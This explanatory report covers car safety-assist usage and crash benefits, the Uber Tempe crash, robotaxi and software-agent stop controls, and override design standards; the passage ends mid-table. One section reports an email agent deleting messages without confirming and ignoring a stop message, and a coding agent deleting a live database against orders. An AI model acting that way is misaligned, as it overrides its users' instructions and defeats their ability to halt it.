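The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, studies whether drivers switch assistance off by checking the settings of cars that owners bring to dealerships for service. Its newest study, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), covers 2,384 cars that observers examined around Washington, D.C., between August and October 2023. Lane systems, which warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, steer the car back, or both, were on in 87 percent of them, up from 51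 percent in the Institute's 2016 observations.

Emergency braking was on in 93 percent of cars both times, but the 2023 figure comes from only 293 cars. The study counted only systems that keep the driver's setting from one trip to the next, and by 2023 most participating carmakers had removed the off setting for emergency braking or made the function come back on at every start.

| Maker | Cars with lane systems | Lane warning or steering on | Lane steering on, where fitted | Emergency braking on |
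|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% | 86% of 96 (F-150 pickups only) |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% | 100% of 9 |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% | 95% of 152 |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% | 97% of 35 |
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% | Not counted |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% | Not counted |
| All | 2,384 | 87% | 76% | 93% of 293 |

The rise from 51 to 87 percent overstates how much drivers' habits changed. The observers spent twice as long with Mazda and Volvo as with any other brand, and those two makers supplied 60 percent of the cars. Among the other brands, 73 percent of cars had a lane system on. Still, lane steering use rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, which took part in both studies. Wakeman (2025), a presentation comparing the two studies, also shows that the lowest rate for any maker rose from 21 to 56 percent.

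IIHS's own summary, *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, credits automakers with largely solving the problem of annoying lane alerts. That is generous, since a quarter of the Hondas had their lane systems off and only about a third of the Fords had the steering on. Use also did not rise steadily with newer cars. It was 79 percent for model year 2017, 92 percent for 2021 and 84 percent for 2023.

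The sample also came from a wealthy, mostly urban area, and the observers saw each car only once. A driver who switches lane keeping off on narrow country roads and on for the highway would count as a user or a non-user depending on the day. However, Cox and colleagues cite a study of the recorders in crashed Hondas that found a gap between functions in the same direction. About twice as many of those cars had forward collision warning or emergency braking on as had a lane system on.

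### What drivers object to

Drivers who switch warnings off mostly say that the warnings annoy them. Lane alerts annoy drivers more than collision alerts do because they sound much more often. Many drivers change lanes without signaling, which sets off a lane warning each time, so most of these alerts come when nothing is wrong and silencing them is a sensible response.

Several studies that Cox and colleagues review suggest how much the type of alert matters:

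- In the 2016 observations, lane alerts that used vibration were 16 percent more likely to be on than alerts that used sound.
- In a large field test, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. They had the lane warning on twice as much as drivers of a car that could only beep.
- In a simulator, drivers found a lane warning with fewer false alerts more agreeable to use.
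- Lane systems that steered earlier and prevented more drifting had higher rates of use on the road.

The 2023 results fit this pattern, since Hyundai and Kia, which mainly use sound for lane alerts, had the lowest rates. But the makers differ in many other ways, so comparing brands cannot isolate the effect of sound.

Drivers also seem to prefer lane systems that steer to those that only warn. In 2016, cars that could steer back into the lane were 35 percent more likely to have their lane system on than cars with only a warning. The 2023 study found a difference of 54 percent, but only 22 of its cars had a warning alone.

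Drivers also leave lane systems on more often when the off control is in a settings menu. The systems were on in 93 percent of those cars and in 81 percent of cars with a button. After adjusting for maker, age, mileage and other factors, Cox and colleagues estimate that a menu made a system 15 percent more likely to be on. They suggest that use increased because the systems were a little harder to switch off.

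Mazda sold cars with both designs, and drivers rarely switched the system off in either. It was off in 1 percent of the 452 cars with a button and none of the 254 with a menu. So a menu probably makes little difference when drivers like a system. Its effect comes from keeping the system on for drivers who dislike it, including some whose car has a real fault.

Many drivers may just keep the factory settings. The speed-limit warning in the 2017 Mazda CX-5 is off by default, according to its manual, and the observers found the warning on in 22 percent of Mazdas. Most of the Honda versions in the study came with the warning on, and it was on in 78 percent of Hondas. Leaving a function on is therefore weak evidence that the driver values it, although the function protects the driver either way.

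The observers did not ask owners why they had switched off emergency braking, so it is unknown how many did so after phantom braking. Fourteen percent of F-150 owners had it off. The truck has an off setting because owners may mount a snow plow or other equipment on the front bumper.

### What the functions prevent

The best recent estimate of the benefit comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. PARTS matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

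The study had no record of how far each car had traveled, so it used how often cars were hit from behind as a stand-in for time on the road. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the one ahead, but not how often another car hits it from behind. If cars without the function hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, and cars with it did so 51 times, the estimated reduction would be 49 percent. The study also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

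| Function | Crashes it should prevent | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a person outside a vehicle | 8.5% fewer (crashes with injuries only) | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane warning alone | Leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
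| Lane warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer | No clear effect |
| The same, with lane centering | Leaving the road | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer | 12% fewer |

Lane centering continuously keeps the car in the middle of the lane, whereas lane keeping acts when the car drifts. Emergency braking reduced crashes by 45.5 percent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in those of 2021 to 2023, so a driver who switches it off in a newer car loses more protection.

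The Institute's figures, which Wakeman gives, are close to the PARTS study's for emergency braking, at 50 percent, but higher for pedestrian braking, at 27 percent, and lane departure warning, at 11 percent. The PARTS study is larger and more recent. However, its police reports and its stand-in for time on the road suit road departures less well, because those happen more often on fast rural roads.

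### How the benefit shrinks

PARTS knew which functions each car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. Its percentages are averages over all equipped cars, including those whose drivers had switched the function off. If a switched-off function prevents nothing, then

average reduction = reduction when on × share of cars with it on

If 93 percent of cars had emergency braking switched on, the crash reduction when it is on would be 49.1 ÷ 0.93, or about 53 percent. For lane keeping, with 87 percent of systems on, it would be 5.3 ÷ 0.87, or about 6 percent. The table applies these figures to 1,000 crashes of the relevant kind that would have happened without the function.

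| Share of drivers who switch it off | Crashes into the vehicle ahead prevented by emergency braking | Road departures prevented by lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 528 | 61 |
| 7% | 491 | 57 |
| 13% | 459 | 53 |
| 25% | 396 | 46 |
| 50% | 264 | 30 |

Emergency braking prevents about 53 fewer crashes in 1,000 for each additional 10% of drivers who switch it off. Lane keeping prevents about six fewer for the same increase.

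Lane keeping matters more than this suggests because road departures are more severe. Among cars without the relevant function, about 5 percent of road departures killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 1 percent of crashes into the vehicle ahead. If a tenth of drivers switched the functions off, there would be about 0.7 more fatal or serious crashes per 1,000 road departures and 0.4 more per 1,000 crashes into the vehicle ahead, based on the reductions in such crashes, including the 12 percent for cars with lane centering. The road departure estimate is very uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for that 12 percent runs from about 1 to 21 percent.

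The shares of cars with each function on are uncertain too. The PARTS cars include older models, whose drivers used lane systems less. If lane keeping was on in only 51 percent of the cars, it would prevent about 10 percent of road departures when on, and drivers who switch it off would lose more protection. Emergency braking was probably on in more than 93 percent of cars, because most drivers could not leave it off, so its effect when on may be closer to 49 percent than 53.

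The calculation also assumes that drivers who switch a function off are like those who leave it on. If people who follow other vehicles closely are the most likely to switch off emergency braking, because it warns them most often, the loss would be larger than the table shows.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A company can also switch off a safety function, and that decision affects everyone its cars might hit. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with its own experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

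According to the NTSB's November 2019 report, Volvo had built the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled both whenever it was driving. Uber was concerned that the two companies' radars would interfere with each other, and the car had no way to give one system priority if both sent braking commands.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, so it did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to then withhold braking for one second, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the software calculated that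 it could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's braking limit, so it sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown.

The limit was about 7 m/s². If the car had braked that hard as soon as it recognized the emergency, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, it would have slowed from about 40 to about 10 miles an hour before reaching Herzberg. Real brakes take a fraction of a second to build up pressure, so the car would have hit her somewhat faster, but still much slower than 39 miles an hour.

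The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who had been streaming a television show on a phone. The operator had looked down for about a third of the trip, looked up about one second before the impact, and did not brake until after it. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one several months earlier.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, which assessed safety risks poorly, oversaw its operators ineffectively and did not guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could review video of its operators from a camera inside the car but rarely did. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's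 weak oversight of testing.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own functions switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that Uber's radar would not have interfered, but the results are consistent with how well emergency braking works in ordinary cars.

Uber had a real technical reason to turn off Volvo's functions, but it made a mistake by replacing them with nothing equivalent while also delaying its own system's braking. These decisions made the ride smoother or the engineering simpler, but they left one person, who had very little to do for most of the trip, to handle an emergency. After the crash, Uber changed its radar so that Volvo's functions could stay on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in its test cars.

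### No off switch, off until the next start, or off for good

The argument for giving drivers no off switch is strongest for emergency braking, because it protects people who had no say in the setting, such as a pedestrian or the family in the car ahead. Without a switch, nobody can forget to turn it back on. But if a misaligned sensor makes a car brake at the same bridge every morning, its driver can only press the accelerator each time until somebody repairs it. The Honda owners' complaints suggest that repairs could take a long time.

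If an assistance function turns back on at the next start, a driver can switch it off for one trip, and forgetting to restore it does less harm. Suppose one driver in five has some reason to switch off emergency braking. If it stays off and none of them restores it, a fifth of the benefit is lost. If it turns back on at each start and those drivers switch it off on one trip in ten, only 2 percent is lost. The drawback is that someone with a permanent reason, such as a plow on the bumper, has to remember to switch it off every time.

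Only a lasting setting fully suits that driver. American law already allows one for airbags. Under rules reproduced on eCFR, an owner can have a dealer or repair shop install a switch that works only with a key or similar object and keeps the airbag off until somebody turns it back on. Borrowers and later owners might inherit such a setting without knowing. Cox and colleagues found no sign of this with lane systems, which were on in 89 percent of used cars and 87 percent of cars still with their first owner, though the researchers could not tell who had last changed the setting.

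For emergency braking, regulators have mostly chosen between the first two options. The American standard goes furthest. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* bars manufacturers from providing any control that stops the system from meeting the standard's performance tests, with a few exceptions:

- Police vehicles may have a secure off switch.
- The braking may switch off in tow mode, in low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system that interferes with it is active.

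The system must also return to its normal mode each time the car starts, unless the driver left the car in low-range four-wheel drive for off-road use.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce the severity of 24,321 injuries. If one driver in ten could and did keep the function off, and the benefits fell in proportion, the standard would save about 36 fewer lives a year and prevent or lessen about 2,400 fewer injuries.

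None of this binds carmakers yet. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. For heavy vehicles, NHTSA (2023) proposed requiring operators to keep emergency braking on whenever the vehicle is in use.

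UN Regulation 152 permits an off control only if switching the function off takes at least two deliberate actions and is impossible above 10 km/h. A warning light must stay on while the function is off, and the function must come back on at each new start. A later amendment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplement 3 to the 01 series of amendments* (2021), clarified that this last requirement does not apply when a stop-start system restarts the engine at a traffic light. Otherwise, a faulty system that the driver had switched off would come back on each time the engine restarted at a light.

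In some cars, switching off electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, also switches off emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplements to the original text and 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to close this gap in the UN rule by requiring at least two deliberate actions there too, so that a driver who wants to spin the wheels in snow does not lose the braking with one press. Australia accepts the UN regulation's technical requirements for braking behind other cars as equivalent to its own, according to the Australian Government (2021). GlobalAutoRegs reports that carmakers and suppliers have also asked the UN working party to use the same wording about restarts in its steering rules.

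The 10 km/h limit stops drivers from digging through menus at speed, but a driver whose car brakes for shadows on the highway has to pull over to switch the function off. That is a reasonable restriction, because the driver can override the braking with the accelerator in the meantime. The American standard would not allow a driver's switch at all, and it includes only two test scenarios for false braking. Until regulators have better evidence that false braking is rare, the UN approach is the safer choice for emergency braking. The United States could keep its ban on a driver's switch and still help owners of faulty cars by letting dealers turn the function off until the repair, with a warning light on the dashboard, much as repair shops can already install airbag switches.

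## Can people stop a robotaxi or a software agent in time?

A driver can override a car with a pedal or switch a function off before setting out. The passenger of a robotaxi, a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel, can only ask for a stop, and the software picks the time and place. Users of software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can be in a similar position when their only way to stop the agent is to send it a message.

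### What a rider can do

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, lets riders end a trip early. According to its help page *In-car features*, they can tap "Pull over" in the app or choose the same option under the cabin preferences on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop. Riders may use the screens, seats and windows, but not the brake pedal or any other control.

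Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a physical STOP button on the ceiling, but pressing it only requests a pull-over, ends the ride and calls support. To make the car stop in its lane, a rider has to pull the door lever all the way up. On Tesla's earlier robotaxis, according to the website Not a Tesla App, an employee in the front passenger seat had a "Stop in Lane" button that riders did not have.

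| Control | Who has it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| "Pull over" in a Waymo | Rider | Looks for a safe spot and stops there |
| "Pull Over" or STOP in a Cybercab | Rider | Stops at the roadside when it safely can, which may take longer on a highway |
| Cybercab door lever, pulled fully | Rider | Stops in its lane, but at high speed may pull over instead |
| "Stop in Lane" in early Tesla robotaxis | Tesla employee | Stops where it is |

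If the next usable shoulder is a mile away, a car traveling at 60 miles an hour takes a minute to reach it after a rider presses the STOP button, though the rider will probably expect it to brake at once. The lever is quicker, but it also opens the door while the car is moving, and the guide warns riders to use it only in immediate danger.

Tesla has a good reason for the delay, since a car that stops in a highway lane may cause a crash. But pulling over can also be frightening. In April 2026, a rider in Dallas posted that a Tesla robotaxi had missed its exit and was trying to pull over on a highway while other cars passed at 80 to 90 miles an hour. A support agent came on the line, but the call dropped seconds later, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*.

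An employee on board a Tesla robotaxi prevented at least one collision by tapping "Stop in Lane," according to Futurism. The car was turning toward a drop-off spot that a delivery truck was backing into. The employee was paid to watch the road and had the button ready. A passenger looking at a phone would have noticed the truck later. "Pull Over" would have been the wrong command, because the car was already pulling over.

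### Circling a parking lot in Phoenix

In December 2024, Mike Johns was riding to the Phoenix airport when his Waymo began driving in circles around a parking lot. Fortune (2025) reported that a support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers but could do little to stop it, and suggested the cause was a "routing issue". WebJosh's *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* says the car made about eight loops before support pulled it over remotely, but ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) says Johns worked out a fix himself after several minutes. Waymo said the delay lasted five minutes and refunded the fare.

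Nobody was hurt, and Johns caught his flight. But the car kept circling for minutes, even though he had noticed the fault and had the company on the line, and the car was moving slowly in a parking lot. He also told ABC13 that he had wondered whether to climb into the driver's seat and whether he could control the car from there.

### Police and firefighters

People outside the car have even less control over it. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 near San Francisco in May 2026 when it drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it while an officer shouted "Stop Waymo", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighborhood. Waymo restricted freeway trips and recalled the software in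 almost 4,000 cars.

Waymo later resumed freeway service, and the problem came back. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed section of the same highway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass patrol cars that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it returns (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It then issued another software recall, which also covers intersections where a person directs traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is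 Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

Emergency responders sometimes need a stopped robotaxi to move. Early on March 1, 2026, a mass shooting in downtown Austin, Texas, killed four people, including the gunman. A Waymo stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car away. That took about two minutes, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

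At a nearby intersection, four or five more Waymos blocked a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances. Police and firefighters waved at them for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, The Austin Chronicle reported. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo. City officials said the first blockage did not affect patient care. A police lieutenant told the council that driverless cars obey traffic lights more than they obey officers.

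In all these cases, the responders knew at once what they wanted the car to do. But hand signals, sirens and shouting, the usual ways to direct a driver, did not work, so they had to go through the company or physically take over the car.

### When every car needs help at once

A company's remote staff can respond quickly when one robotaxi has a problem but far too slowly when a thousand do. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

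The director of the city's emergency department testified at the hearing that the department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo blamed a surge of requests for remote help. It has since adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

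The company would not tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, a ratio that affects how long cars wait when many need help at once. Suppose 1,500 cars need help at the same time, each takes an operator two minutes, and 50 operators are on duty. Clearing the queue would take an hour, though the same 50 could answer almost immediately on a normal day. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a legal scholar adds that if the outage had also taken down wireless networks, the cars could not have received any remote help.

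During the blackout, the robotaxis created a hazard by stopping, which was their fallback. A rider's stop button would not have helped the ambulance crew, because the cars had already stopped.

### California's 30 seconds

California now sets time limits for some interventions in driverless cars. Under section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, a remote operator must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, whether they phone or speak through a device on the car. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, move it as directed or let the official move it. If the car has an override that someone at the scene can use, police and firefighters must have access to it. Officials can also order cars out of an emergency area, and the company must pass that order to its fleet within two minutes. The section took effect on July 1, 2026, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous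 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced matching rules in April.

This would have helped in the blackout if Waymo had enough staff to comply. It helps less on a freeway, where a car going 65 miles an hour covers almost 900 meters in 30 seconds, before the official has explained anything. The law also does not limit how long the car may then take to stop. The November incidents happened four months after the section took effect, and the officer on Interstate 280 got a result by blocking the car's path.

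Companies also decide how much a responder has to do. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) tells an officer who wants to stop a car to pull up behind it with lights and siren on, wait until it parks and its hazard lights flash rapidly, and then speak to Tesla. To drive the car, an officer must be in uniform and show identification to its camera so that a Tesla employee can grant access. These checks keep thieves out, but they depend on a working connection and an available employee. To keep cars out of an area, the officer must give the area's latitude and longitude, whereas California's law allows a street address or intersection.

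The plan also has steps that need no phone call. Responders can box the car in, chock its wheels or hold a door open to keep it parked. These steps work well on a stationary car.

### The inbox agent that did not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (keeping AI systems to what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, let a software agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She had told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it continued after she ordered it to stop by instant message. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent stopped when she killed all the processes on that computer. Dataconomy reported that it had deleted more than 200 emails by then.

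Yue noticed the fault, understood it and decided to stop the agent while it was still running. Her command reached the chat but had no effect. The control that worked was on another machine, so she lost more time getting to it.

A chat message is a weak stop control because it goes to the same program that is misbehaving. Some agents may not read the message until they finish what they are doing, and the model must then interpret it correctly. Killing the process works regardless of how the model would have interpreted the message. Yue's messages were like pulling the control column on the 737 MAX, which no longer interrupted the trim motor as it had on earlier 737s, and killing the processes was like using the cutout switches.

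Yue had tested the agent on a smaller "toy" inbox, where it worked well, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She believes her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent whose working memory is full replaces older text with a summary. If so, the summary may have left out her instruction to confirm first. The test could not have revealed this problem, because a small inbox would not have filled the memory.

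Some software agents can do damage before anyone can react. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin found out afterwards, so a faster stop button would not have saved the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent works on from live ones.

The faster an agent works, the more it can do before a person stops it. If an agent deletes one email a second and its user needs a minute to reach the right computer, it will delete 60 emails first. An agent that deletes them in batches could empty the inbox in that time.

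### How often people interrupt agents

The best usage data come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which studied its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes the study, gives these figures:

- Half of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages, last 45 seconds or less.
- The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.
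- New users interrupt about 5 percent of the time, and experienced users about 9 percent.
- New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions in over 40 percent.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, CFA UK's copy of the main findings, suggests that experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead watch and step in. The Decoder is more skeptical, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both are fair readings of a rise of four percentage points. Approving each action lets users block it before it starts, while an interruption usually comes afterward. Users who make this change therefore depend more on noticing problems quickly, which is much harder in a 45-minute turn than in a 45-second one.

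Interrupting is at least familiar to these users. Anthropic found in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who interrupts one turn in eleven gets more practice at it in a week than most pilots get with the cutout switches in a career. But the figures cover one coding tool, whose user is usually at the keyboard, and do not show how long each interruption took to work or what the agent had already changed.

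### Halting safely

Overriding a robotaxi or a software agent starts with the same steps as overriding an aircraft or a car. A person has to notice the fault, find a control that acts on it and use it before the damage is done. In every case here, the control that worked did not depend on the faulty software.

The comparison with Flight 302 fails once the stop has taken effect. After an email-sorting agent's processes are dead, nothing gets worse and the user can take as long as necessary to look at the damage, whereas the flight's crew could not simply switch everything off and wait. This makes a broad, crude cutout a much better choice for most software agents than it was for the 737.

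Stopping a machine is not always safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving records between two databases can leave both incomplete, and one managing a power grid or a patient's medication may leave work that somebody has to take over at once. A parked robotaxi is usually harmless, but one that stops in front of an ambulance can delay it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt them through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them "to a halt in a safe state". The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

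The clause sets no time limit for stopping a system. It also does not specify how much effort the stop may take, where the control has to be or whether it must work when the rest of the system is failing. It does not define a safe state either, and the San Francisco blackout shows that a halt can itself be dangerous. Running to another computer to kill every process could arguably count as "a similar procedure". Standards for emergency stops on factory machines are more specific. Some vagueness is understandable in a law that covers uses from exam scoring to border control, where the right stopping time varies widely, but it means the clause alone does not ensure that anyone can stop a system in time.

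The duty does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. That amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into products from August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Even then, the clause would not directly cover most of the cases above, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, and an agent that tidies a personal inbox would not normally count as high-risk.

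## How can an override path be designed and tested?

Rules for factory machines, airliners and nuclear control rooms are more specific than the AI Act about how people should be able to overrule a machine. But they tend to cover the control itself better than how a surprised person will find it, decide to use it and cope afterwards.

### Emergency stops on machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard also known as ISO 13850, sets these principles for emergency stops:

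- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and takes priority over every other function, but it must not impair protective ones such as the release of a trapped person.
- The machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not restart the machine.
- Dangerous movement ends without creating new hazards and without anyone having to do anything more.
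- Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before using it.

The last principle lets a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine hit the button at once, so the designer has to weigh the consequences in advance. According to ISO, some stops cut the power immediately, while others bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting it, and the choice depends on a risk assessment. A stop normally covers the whole machine. Designers may give parts of the machine separate stops if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but workers must then be able to tell which part each device stops.

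The 737 MAX cutout switches broke two of these principles, because restoring the power let MCAS act again, and with the power off the pilots had to correct a mistrim by hand. Summer Yue's chat message had no priority over her email agent's other work, and a Cybercab rider has to choose between the STOP button and the door lever.

These principles suit machines that are safe when they stop. The standard excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and an airliner cannot stop in flight. It also treats the stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not a substitute. A similar principle for aircraft would have made it harder for Boeing to rely on pilots to make up for its use of a single sensor.

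### Controls on the flight deck

The FAA adopted a rule on cockpit equipment, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR) requires that trained pilots be able to reach and use the controls in a way that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must also behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their own errors.

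The guidance on meeting this rule, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), includes several points that matter for overrides:

- Controls needed to regain control of the aircraft should be usable in dense smoke and severe vibration.
- Tasks should not need exceptional strength, and manufacturers should consider pilots' age and gender when judging what is exceptional.
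- A switch's position is not enough feedback if the crew needs to know how the system actually responded.
- Guards against accidental use should not be so elaborate that a crew can't shut down an engine reliably and in time.

The power button on the Lexus ES 350, with its three-second hold, had the problem described in the last point. The guidance also recommends that the steps for disengaging an autopilot mode be the same in every mode. Pulling the column on the MAX was similarly inconsistent, because its effect on the trim motor depended on whether MCAS was active.

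The guidance on the rule exempts systems that run by themselves, or that pilots only switch on and off, from the requirements for predictable behavior and a means to intervene. Its examples are engine computers and the yaw dampers that reduce side-to-side swinging. MCAS also ran without the pilots selecting it, so a manufacturer could have argued that it was exempt. That exemption makes little sense for a function that can move the stabilizer far enough to overpower the crew.

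Manufacturers may also assume a qualified crew trained on the equipment, and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* allows the same assumption in Europe. The American rule excludes errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand. The NTSB notes that another rule, 14 CFR 25.672, requires that pilots can initially counteract certain failures without exceptional skill or strength. This requirement covers only the initial response, which is an important limit because the crew of flight 302 could hold the nose up at first but then had to keep doing it for minutes.

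The FAA's guidance also says it is not feasible to set criteria for how often crew errors may occur in an evaluation, and that a test without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry reported that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. By contrast, regulators require manufacturers to show that catastrophic equipment failures are extremely improbable.

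The choice of pilots for these tests also matters. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) concludes that current guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. It describes pilots from customers such as airlines as generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft, and recommends involving them early, before design changes become expensive. This advice is voluntary, and the paper notes that a representative group can be costly and hard to assemble.

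### Nuclear control rooms

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control rooms against its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). Applicants first have to study problems at earlier plants, decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and identify the human actions that matter most for safety. They then test the complete design with operating crews in a simulator that reproduces the control room and the plant's behavior.

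The test crews should be licensed operators, not engineers or trainers, and nobody from the design team should take part. Under these conditions, Boeing could not have used its test pilots' responses as evidence of how airline crews respond. The review also continues after the plant opens, to monitor whether operators keep performing well.

A simulator test involves few people because a plant has only a handful of crews, and those crews know that something will go wrong. The test can expose a confusing display or an impossible deadline, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake that only one crew in 50 would make.

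### Where responses break down

Strength and reach are easier to test than attention, but attention fails more often. Feary, Mumaw and Billman, in *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement*, described an analysis of 28 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of what their aircraft was doing. The analysis looked for the point where the sequence from alert to recovery first broke down:

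| Where the response first failed | Events |
|---|---|
| Noticing the hazard | 20 |
| Understanding it or choosing the right action | 7 |
| Carrying out the action | 1 |

Across the 51 hazards in these events, 16 failures occurred because the aircraft gave no alert, and 10 because the pilots did not detect the alert. In five cases pilots seemed unable to detect a loud, persistent warning that they were close to the ground.

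Strength still matters despite these figures. If a pilot never reached for a control, nobody can tell whether they could have moved it, so counting only the first failure hides later ones. The sample also leaves out successful recoveries, and there are no public figures on how often those happen. Flight 302 would probably count as a failure of execution, since its crew chose the cutout switches and then could not turn the wheel. Still, a test that measures only reach and force would have missed the first problem in 27 of the 28 events.

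### Six checks

A test of the whole override path needs to combine the strengths of these methods. The table lists six checks, each with a pass criterion and evidence that it is worth making.

| Check | Pass criterion | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Create the fault at its source, with all its side effects | People still choose a control that works | Strong: Boeing tested the stabilizer movement without the alerts that accompanied it on all three flights |
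| Use ordinary users who don't know what is coming | Only each person's first response counts | Moderate: two experiments with 18 and 20 pilots |
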